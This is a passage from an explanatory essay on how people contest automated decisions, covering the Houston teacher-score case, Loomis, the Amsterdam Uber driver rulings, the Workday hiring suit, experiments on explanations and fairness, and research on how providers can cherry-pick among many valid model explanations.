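On 4 May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial. He had not found that any score was wrong, and he rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that it was irrational to judge them by EVAAS. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". For the due process claim, a score was accurate if SAS had calculated it from the right data, by its own method, with working software. According to Education Week (2017), the system put teachers of high-achieving students and of children still learning English at risk of lower scores. Recalculating their scores correctly would not have helped those teachers, because the fault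 would lie in the method.

The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers never got to check their scores. Employees of a private company could not have used the same argument, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds only public bodies.

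### Loomis and the secret risk score

Ten months before the Houston ruling, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had accepted the use of a score with secret weights in a criminal case, State v. Loomis. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge referred to his result from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The developer treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy. The court answered that he could check the facts about himself that the score was based on.

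The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to base a prison sentence or its length on them. Any report containing a score also had to warn the judge that:

- the method is secret
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as dangerous
- no study had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many members of minorities as high-risk

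These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help a defendant find an error. Loomis could have noticed a conviction wrongly listed as his, but if the program had miscalculated his score from correct facts, neither he nor the judge could have known. He also couldn't compare his score with those of similar defendants.

In a footnote, Smith described the score in Loomis as a "non-determinative factor". The main difference between the two cases is that Smith had evidence that Houston's scores did determine who lost their job. A litigant who wants to check a secret score may therefore first have to prove how much it affected the decision. The Houston teachers could do this with the district's written targets, but a sentencing judge rarely leaves such evidence.

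### Which decisions about the drivers were automated

The drivers in Amsterdam faced a similar obstacle. With their union's support, they had used the GDPR to ask the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain several systems. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases largely in their favour. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), reports that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions with serious effects, but granted most of the requests. These included requests about how Uber assigned rides and set fares, and how Ola estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

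The hardest dispute concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Three of them had received messages that did not say what they had done. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two employees then made the decision, under internal rules that required them to consider other facts too. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court was not convinced, because Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the result and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers. The court did not consider the review "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, and treated the three decisions as fully automated.

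The fourth driver lost because Uber had told this driver which behaviour led to the closure and had held a personal interview beforehand, which persuaded the court that a human had really been involved. An interview lets a driver respond to an accusation, which may be more useful than a description of the software. But the employee who conducts it may still rely on a fraud alert that the driver cannot examine. Metikoš criticises the court's narrow reading for this reason, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

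### What Uber had to disclose

For the automated decisions, the court ordered the companies to disclose which factors they had taken into account and how they had weighted them "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the drivers had to be able to challenge the decision, and that PDF files did not satisfy their right to receive their data in a machine-readable form.

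Aggregate weights alone would do little to help a driver accused of fraud, who also needs the facts of their own case to understand the reasons for the decision. If Uber disclosed that cancelled trips count most, followed by unusual routes, the driver would know what kind of behaviour looks suspicious but not which trips had triggered the alert. The driver therefore could not respond that a passenger had cancelled those trips or that a road was closed.

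The companies objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to evade detection. The court held that these concerns did not justify withholding everything, because disclosing only part of the information would protect the companies sufficiently. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling more broadly, as barring companies from citing trade secrets to withhold relevant information. Metikoš's more cautious account, in which companies can still keep some details secret, fits the court's reasoning better.

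### The dispute over whether Uber had complied

Six months later, the drivers were back in court because they considered Uber's new explanation inadequate. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court agreed with two of them. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from their union, ADCU, says Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision. Uber had also argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge thought it possible that Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found the explanation sufficient for a third driver.

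Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the amount would keep growing until it complied. The judge expected this to be enough incentive, but a company of Uber's size might rather pay about €1.5 million a year than reveal how it detects fraud. The penalty also doesn't establish that the drivers were innocent. They had spent years fighting over what Uber had to tell them, and had yet to argue about whether the accusation was true.

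In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over its automated decisions about drivers, after a French human rights group had complained on behalf of more than 170 of them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, without any human involvement. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and that Uber said it would appeal. As with the Austrian ban on KSV1870's scoring, the authority could act without first finding out whether the software was right about any particular person.

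Drivers have also begun to use their own data as evidence. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a class action against Uber, reports estimates that economists made from trip records drivers had obtained through access requests. Under Uber's automated pricing and ride assignment, they estimated, 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less, with an average loss of £5,337. These are the claimant's preliminary figures, and Uber can argue that hourly earnings fell for other reasons, such as more drivers or fewer passengers. But the drivers could produce them without an explanation of Uber's algorithm. Such calculations are much easier with machine-readable files than with PDFs.

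### The applicants suing Workday

American employers, unlike lenders, generally don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the company Workday and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination in a federal court in California. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application. In July 2024, that timing helped persuade Judge Rita Lin to let the main claims proceed.

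Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA said that lenders decide about loans. Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had delegated part of the hiring process to its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

The parties then argued over which applicants the case covered. Workday wanted to exclude people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a set of AI tools it had bought in 2024, because those tools used different technology. In July 2025 Lin included them and ordered Workday to provide a list of the employers that had switched the tools on. The court had not yet examined whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage. To show that it did, the applicants need results for many people of different ages, which they can't collect without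 knowing which employers used the tools.

### What 168 disputes show about access to evidence

In these cases the challengers spent much of their effort on obtaining evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for the same pattern in 168 disputes over algorithms in 19 countries, from credit and policing to welfare benefits. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which an attempt to contest a decision can fail:

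- **Opacity:** the person gets no reason, like the three Uber drivers at first.
- **Explanation without evidence:** the person gets a reason but cannot check it.
- **Evidence without a forum:** the person could prove an error but has nowhere to take the proof.
- **A forum without standards:** reviewers can decide as they like.
- **Standards without remedies:** a successful challenge changes nothing. Houston's unwillingness to correct a known mistake promptly comes close to this.

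Stewart argues that most laws on explanations address only the first problem, and proposes giving people a right to test the system themselves. The survey compares the outcomes of disputes with how much evidence the challengers had obtained.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
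| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The only success without access was against California's unemployment agency, which had locked many people out of their benefits. The agency gave way to public and political pressure. The six failures with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

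Stewart warns against concluding that a challenger who obtains evidence is almost sure to win, because the pattern almost certainly reflects which disputes end up in each row. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop the matter before a court rules. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. In all these situations, access and success would go together even if the evidence had changed no one's mind. Resources have a similar effect. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they also have investigators, lawyers and the power to impose penalties.

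Stewart's measure of access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, a dispute counted as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they said only that the system was biased. But a specific claim is more likely to succeed however the challenger arrived at it. Someone who correctly guesses that a system penalises older people could add a success to the "partial" row without having seen any documents, while a vague complaint that fails would go in the "none" row.

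Access was also sometimes what the challengers had sued for. Stewart records the Dun & Bradstreet case as a success with full access, although the Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive. The case list has four rows for the Amsterdam dispute and records full access in three of them, although a judge found in October 2023 that Uber was still withholding information. It is also hard to see how the plaintiffs had full access in two of the platform cases, Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh. Both reached the US Supreme Court on the question of whether the complaint stated a valid claim, and at that stage plaintiffs have usually not yet received the defendant's internal documents.

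"Success" is also defined broadly, to include settlements of at least $50,000, findings by regulators and policy changes. The Apple Card inquiry counts as a success because Goldman Sachs changed its policies, although the regulator cleared the bank of discrimination.

Stewart classified all the cases alone. Two weeks later, Stewart reclassified 50 of them and reached the same answer on access in 47. This shows that Stewart applied the rules consistently, but not that another researcher would have agreed. Some cases seem to have been hard to classify. Stewart discusses three failed lawsuits as examples of litigants losing despite having access, but the case list records all three as lacking it. The list also contains 14 resolved cases without access, while the main table has 11. Using 14 would lower the success rate for these cases only from 9% to 7%, so these discrepancies matter less than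 how Stewart defined access.

The survey can also be used to test whether good explanations help. Among challengers with access, those who had received a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 disputes, and those who had received none won 33 of 35. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. Stewart infers from this that being able to check a decision matters much more than what the organisation says about it. The Houston case, which isn't in the survey, supports that view. The survey figures are weak evidence for it, because nearly everyone with access won, which left a better explanation almost no room to make a difference, and only four challengers had a detailed explanation without access. A good explanation may also have helped some challengers work out which evidence to ask for.

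### When a defendant withholds evidence

Besides ordering disclosure and imposing penalties, courts can draw a conclusion from a missing explanation or missing evidence. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this when Uber failed to explain what its reviewers had contributed, and so did the American court that overturned the air traffic controllers' dismissals. A US federal court can treat a disputed fact as established if a party disobeys an order to disclose evidence about it. If a party has destroyed evidence, the court can sometimes tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. But for electronic records, federal rules allow that assumption only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, so a lender that routinely deletes old versions of its model would often avoid it.

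The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an easily understandable way. The court can also take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

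Suppose an insulin pump with AI software gives a patient a dangerous overdose, and the manufacturer defies a court order to hand over the pump's records. The patient no longer has to find the fault in the software. They still have to prove that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury, although the directive makes causation easier to prove if the injury is typical of such a defect.

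A refused borrower or a dismissed driver will rarely benefit from this, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and violations of privacy are not enough on their own. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more of these people. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused, and the Commission had cited discrimination in recruitment as an example of the harm it had in mind. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so someone who sues over a lost job or a refused loan still depends mainly on the GDPR and national rules of evidence.

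## Experiments on whether explanations lead people to accept or to contest

The Houston teachers and the Amsterdam drivers had union support, but someone who opens a refusal letter at home often has to decide from the letter alone whether to dispute it. Researchers have tested how explanations affect people in that position, mostly by asking how fair the decision seems. Fairness ratings don't measure whether people understand a decision or notice that it is wrong. The loan applicant whose lender had overlooked an old account could feel respected by the letter about credit history and understand it perfectly, but still not check whether the lender had recorded two years of history or five.

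### Feeling fairly treated

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had refused. Everyone saw which information the bank had asked for, such as income and credit score. The researchers then varied four things at random:

- whether the bank explained how much each item had counted and what would have secured the loan
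- whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence
- whether Kim could appeal, either by sending objections and new information for a reassessment or by having a different person decide afresh
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

Participants rated the bank's information and its procedure on scales from −3 to 3. The researchers expressed the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which is 0 if a feature makes no difference:

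ηp² = variation due to the feature / (variation due to the feature + unexplained variation)

The explanation improved ratings of the information (0.22), and the chance to appeal improved ratings of the procedure (0.14). The employee's checks had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure (below 0.01). Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a voice, though their average rating on that point rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal.

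The researchers expected explanations to change how much difference an appeal made, because an explanation can reveal something to object to. They found no sign of this. In a preliminary study, 28 of 58 people wanted to contest the factors or their weights, but participants in the main study were generally content with the bank's factors. The researchers had left out sex and marital status, which might have provoked more objections.

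*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that explanations based on decision trees made an AI loan system seem more just, even to users it had refused, and that a chance to appeal also improved their perceptions.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between two hiring systems. Six features of the systems varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the average probability that people chose a system.

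| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human involved in the decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Human involvement mattered far more here than in Kim's story, perhaps because the human made the final decision instead of checking a few uncertain cases. The result for explanations is harder to interpret because respondents read only the words "Meaningful explanation". Their choices show that they wanted an explanation, but not how they would have reacted to it.

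The experiment also tested why people want an appeal. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more errors. Among 100 qualified applicants, an appeal could help 10 if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and 30 if it wrongly rejects 30%. But job seekers valued an appeal about equally at both rates, with any difference smaller than the five points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. The popularity of an appeal is therefore poor evidence that it corrects errors. Job seekers may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. They may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish these explanations.

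### Reasons with little content

If people value an explanation partly as a courtesy, a nearly empty one may be enough to calm them. In *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) tested this with customers of an online shopping platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when buyers appeared to lack the money. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the sample contained 16,399 blocked purchases, worth about $164 on average. For every seventh one, the researchers added a sentence to the standard message: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

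Customers who received this sentence were 7.4% less likely to complain to customer support. According to the same account, every customer who received only the standard message complained, which may reflect how the researchers chose the sample. The effect is small, but the sentence contained nothing that could help a customer find a mistake. If 50 of 1,000 blocks were wrong and the sentence deterred everyone equally, about four customers with valid complaints would not make them.

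In a follow-up experiment, people who failed a visual test and could not retake it found a statement of the algorithm's purpose as satisfying as an explanation of their mistakes. Those who could retake it preferred the explanation of their mistakes. People may therefore be harder to satisfy with a vague reason when they have a use for a better one. In another experiment, the researchers gave participants extra work and told some that they had been singled out to do it without extra pay. People found even this openly unfair reason more satisfying than no reason.

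Psychologists call a statement that looks like a reason but adds no information "placebic". A talk summary from MSI, a marketing research institute, reports that stating the algorithm's purpose protected customer satisfaction better than a placebic explanation did. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany about government decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. Some participants read only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Others read the general criteria, with or without an explanation of how they applied to the person. Reasons about the individual case made decisions seem fairer than abstract reasons or none, and the effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones. But participants had no way to check whether the individual reasons were true, and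 false reasons might have made the decisions seem just as fair.

### Understanding the decision

Participants given Kim's story agreed more strongly that the bank had helped Kim understand the decision when the bank had explained it. This was the participants' opinion, and the researchers did not test anyone's understanding.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran such a test, but with advice instead of a refusal. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for others to start drawing a US public pension. After each of ten practice cases, participants learned the correct answer. One group also received a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should start later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received a placebic explanation, such as that starting at 70 would pay the most in the long run. A third group received no explanation.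 All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

The useful explanations clearly led to better answers than the placebic ones. It was less certain that they led to better answers than no explanation, although people given useful explanations earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were useful or placebic.

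A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss the difference between the two explanations. People who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than those who got nothing, so the experiment does not show that empty explanations reassure people. The satisfaction measure was also crude, because two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Shymanski and colleagues cite conflicting earlier results. In one study, empty and real explanations raised trust equally, and in another, empty ones raised it only if people thought a human had written them.

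### Spotting an error

Someone can understand a rule and still miss a wrong entry in their file. To measure whether an explanation helps people find errors, researchers have to show them some wrong decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of design, asking participants to judge whether an AI system's answers are correct. According to the paper, the system must make enough mistakes. If 98 of 100 answers are right, a participant who accepts every answer scores 98%, and every type of explanation appears to work. The problems must also be too hard for participants to solve easily themselves, or they won't need the explanation.

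Neither the study of Kim's loan nor the study of job seekers asked anyone to find an error. A suitable test could give participants the true details of several applicants and their refusal letters, base some of the refusals on a wrong entry, and count how many of these errors participants found.

There is more evidence about people who use AI advice to make decisions about others, and an appeal may go to such a person. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators choosing between ideas followed an AI system's advice to reject more often when it came with a written explanation. Some of that advice was wrong, and they rejected more ideas that an expert panel would have kept. An employee who sees the system's explanation while reviewing a refusal could make the same mistake.

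Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that explanations can also lead people to resist an AI's recommendation. Participants acting as lenders were more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank employee with a similar bonus may have the same reason to avoid them.

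### Participants with no case of their own

Money changed what people wanted to know in Chan's experiment, so the other experiments may not show how people respond when they have something at stake. Participants in Kim's experiment lost nothing by the refusal. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant because people tend to judge a decision as fairer when it favours them, and they acknowledged that people who had been refused a loan themselves might react differently. Wang and colleagues studied people who were looking for work, but the systems were hypothetical and an appeal took no time or effort. In reality, some people who say they value an appeal will not file one.

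Refused applicants also know facts about their own circumstances that experimental participants do not. The man who disputed the age of his address with SCHUFA knew when he had moved, but participants reading about Kim could not tell whether the bank had recorded Kim's income correctly. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors people would find in their own files.

None of the participants had a lawyer. A lawyer can notice what a letter leaves out and demand the missing records, so an explanation that calms most readers might still be useful in a lawsuit. Ordinary people seem to want such help. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people affected by public-sector AI asked for help understanding decisions, support in contesting them, and clarity about who was responsible.

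### What experts on AI regulation found missing

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions for about 90 minutes each. Some had advised the European Commission on AI or worked on the AI Act. The experts sorted 40 cards showing ways to explain or contest decisions, and commented on a map of 648 research papers. They also discussed a system that France's family benefits agency uses to predict fraud. The system covers 13 million households, and the agency selects about 100,000 of them for detailed investigation each year. The experts had to advise both the agency and a fictional woman flagged by the system.

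Many said that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, but they distinguished two kinds. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works. A normative one gives the reasons that justify its decisions and its use, and identifies who is responsible. The agency might tell the woman that frequent changes in her income had raised her score. To dispute the use of that factor, she would also need to know why the agency treats such changes as a sign of fraud. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) likewise argues that people who contest a decision need its rationale as well as information about the system. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) had criticised most earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves, and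 argued that explanations should cover why an organisation built and introduced the system.

The experts also saw too few ways for people to act together. One thought the woman "doesn't stand a chance" on her own, because the system's indicators worked against people like her and she could do little about them. If the agency had applied its rule correctly, her file might contain no error to dispute. A class action or a civil society organisation could challenge the pattern across many cases, but the experts thought the EU had not explored these routes enough.

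Even the experts paid little attention to ways of resolving a dispute outside court, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Most knew the judicial routes well but knew little about the alternatives, and several had never come across the design research on contesting AI decisions. The experts were also unsure whether the EU, national authorities or public institutions had to work out what the rules on explanation require in practice.

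The researchers recruited some of the experts through their own contacts and interviewed no benefit recipients. The study is therefore better evidence of gaps in European law and research than of what stops people from contesting a decision.

### When the decision is right

A provider can reply that reassuring people is fine when its decision is correct. A borrower who could not have repaid the loan gains little from months of appeals, and an honest explanation may spare them the effort. One of the experts spoke of a "good faith obligation" not to obstruct acceptable decisions merely because they are inconvenient. Another feared that an agency that explained its decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Yurrita and colleagues also want explanations to make a system seem fair only when it is.

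The reply is sound for correct decisions, but the provider sends its letters without knowing which refusals are wrong. A good explanation should therefore discourage people with no case more than people with one. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal if they received no explanation. These invented figures compare two letters:

| Explanation | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals |
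|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Vague, friendly letter | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Letter with the recorded data and the rule | 225 | 80 | 305 |

The same number of people avoid a pointless appeal with either letter. A lender that counts only complaints would still prefer the vague letter because it leads to 55 fewer complaints, all of which would have come from people the lender should have accepted.

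## One loan decision, many explanations: the Tübingen experiments

A lender can discourage appeals with a precise, accurate letter if several accurate explanations exist and it may choose among them. The refused-loan example showed this for a formula with three inputs, where the lender could truthfully cite either credit history or income. Bordt and colleagues at the University of Tübingen examined how much choice a provider has when the model is more complicated.

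Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. A witness in court can report or hide her motive for leaving the house, but a model is a function that assigns a score to every possible set of inputs. An analyst can measure how the score changes when the applicant's values change slightly, how far the applicant is from approval, or how the applicant compares with other people, but nothing in the function makes one of these measurements the reason for the refusal.

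Many of the measurements are therefore defensible. Researchers can discard a method whose results stay the same when the model changes, since it evidently doesn't describe the model. But they can't rank the methods that pass such checks, because they have no correct explanation to compare them with. A provider with an interest in the outcome can then pick the explanation that suits it without making a false statement that a challenger could expose.

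The claim about true reasons does not apply to every question about a complicated model. Some questions have definite answers, such as whether the model would have approved this woman if her file had said "male". But there is no definite answer to which of dozens of inputs was the main reason. The argument is therefore strongest against explanations that rank reasons, such as feature attributions and American adverse action notices. A correctly calculated counterfactual is true, but the provider decides which one to send, and that is the difficulty.

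### The provider's four choices

A provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data.

Bordt and colleagues compared explanation methods on Adult-Income, a set of US census records from 1994 with 12 facts about each person. Their model was a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and was right 87% of the time. They explained its prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals and can use them to rank the inputs. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the result to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. The researchers accept that these methods measure different things and say this is their point, since a provider may use any of them. They took the example from the first six people in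 the test data rather than searching the whole set for an extreme case.

Each method also has settings. One SHAP setting determines how it fills in facts about the applicant that it has not yet included in the calculation. It can use values from anyone in the data, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the facts already included. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent.

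Suppose a lender's score equals a person's income in thousands. The average score is 40 for everyone and 30 for women, and the applicant is a woman who earns 20. SHAP divides the 20-point gap between her score and the overall average among the features.

| Missing facts come from | Share of sex | Share of income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| People like the applicant | −5 | −15 | −20 |

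In the second row, the fact that she is a woman lowers the expected score from 40 to 30 if SHAP adds sex before income, and changes nothing if it adds sex after income. SHAP averages −10 and 0 to get −5. A lender with this formula could report that sex played no part, which is true of the formula. A challenger could use the second row's setting to report that her sex lowered her score by five points, which reflects women's lower earnings in the data.

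Counterfactual methods give a lender even more explanations to choose from. The German Credit data contain 20 facts about each borrower and a label for good or bad credit risk. Using one common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a lender that sends only one withholds at least 99 others that are just as true.

The lender also chooses the model. On a set of diabetes records, the researchers trained a linear regression, which uses a weighted sum, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models predicted whether a patient's disease would progress more than the median, and were right 71% and 74% of the time. They agreed on 94% of their predictions (the other 6% are a case of predictive multiplicity). Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, SHAP could divide that prediction among the inputs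 quite differently.

Changing the model can also invalidate a counterfactual. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient boosted tree also worked for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many short counterfactual explanations that changed a single measurement, but a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

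To show how the choice of reference data affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues constructed an artificial example with two groups, which could stand for men and women. They explained one person's result twice, comparing that person first with their own group and then with everyone. Changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. This shows only that such a shift is possible, but it matters for discrimination claims. If a lender compares a woman only with other women, SHAP cannot attribute any of the result to her sex, because everyone in the reference group is the same sex.

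### How often explanations disagree

Later studies measured how common such differences are. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 if two explanations put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) varied the model instead, training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and selecting the cases in which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their SHAP explanations was below 0.5. On average, two tree-based models agreed much better (0.676) than a tree-based model and logistic regression (0.415).

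Some of the differences would matter in a lawsuit. One of the datasets contains defendants scored by COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in logistic regression. In the Adult-Income data, sex was consistently among the top three factors for logistic regression but not for the tree-based model. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would suspect discrimination in only one of the models, although both had made the same predictions about these people.

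The study probably overstates the effect of the model. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP differently for the tree-based models than for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the calculation. When Thackshanaramana used LIME on five of the datasets, the gap in average agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a simple linear formula to every model, which makes different models look more alike.

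### Choosing an explanation on purpose

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, show how a lender could exploit this variety. They ran several counterfactual programs on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the applicant's other investments, and another changed only the entry for a bank account. A third changed all 14 facts in the file, including the applicant's sex. By switching programs, the lender could include any of these facts in the explanation. The lender could also adjust a program's settings, or rerun a program that uses random numbers until it gave a result the lender liked. Switching between attributions and counterfactuals from one customer to the next would be riskier for the lender because the letters would look different.

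Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, with 40 datasets, 12 explanation methods and more than 192,000 explanations. They found that someone choosing among several counterfactuals could include the features they wanted and leave out those they wanted to hide.

Hiding discrimination is the best-known motive for choosing one explanation over another, but Goethals and colleagues describe others. A provider might want to avoid blame for a poor model or deter applicants it doesn't want. Some developers could go further than selecting among true explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) recount in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers have also built models designed to deceive SHAP and LIME.

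### A definition of cherry-picking

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou returned to the problem with two other researchers in January 2026. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define the practice by comparing the explanation a provider sends with the ones it could have sent. The candidates for a person x are all the explanations that the provider's models and methods would produce. A function u(x, e) measures how good each candidate e is by the provider's chosen standard, such as changing as few facts as possible. The provider ranks the candidates by u, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if

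rank(e) > 1

In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Two of the five candidate explanations matter here.

| She would have been accepted as | Facts changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| a man with an income of €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| a woman of 31 with a permanent job and €26,000 | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, after scaling each change to a number between 0 and 1. For the first candidate it is √(0.3² + 1²), and for the second √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²).

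If the lender's standard is the fewest changes, it has to send the first explanation, which reveals that her sex mattered. Sending the second would be cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the candidates, switch its standard to the shortest distance, and present the second explanation as the best one. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out part of how it chose. Both standards are reasonable, so an auditor who learns only that the lender used the shortest distance has no obvious reason to object.

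### What an auditor can detect

An auditor's chances of detecting manipulated explanations depend on how much of the procedure the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult-Income data with a fictional provider who secretly avoided any explanation that involved changing a person's sex, marital status or family relationship.

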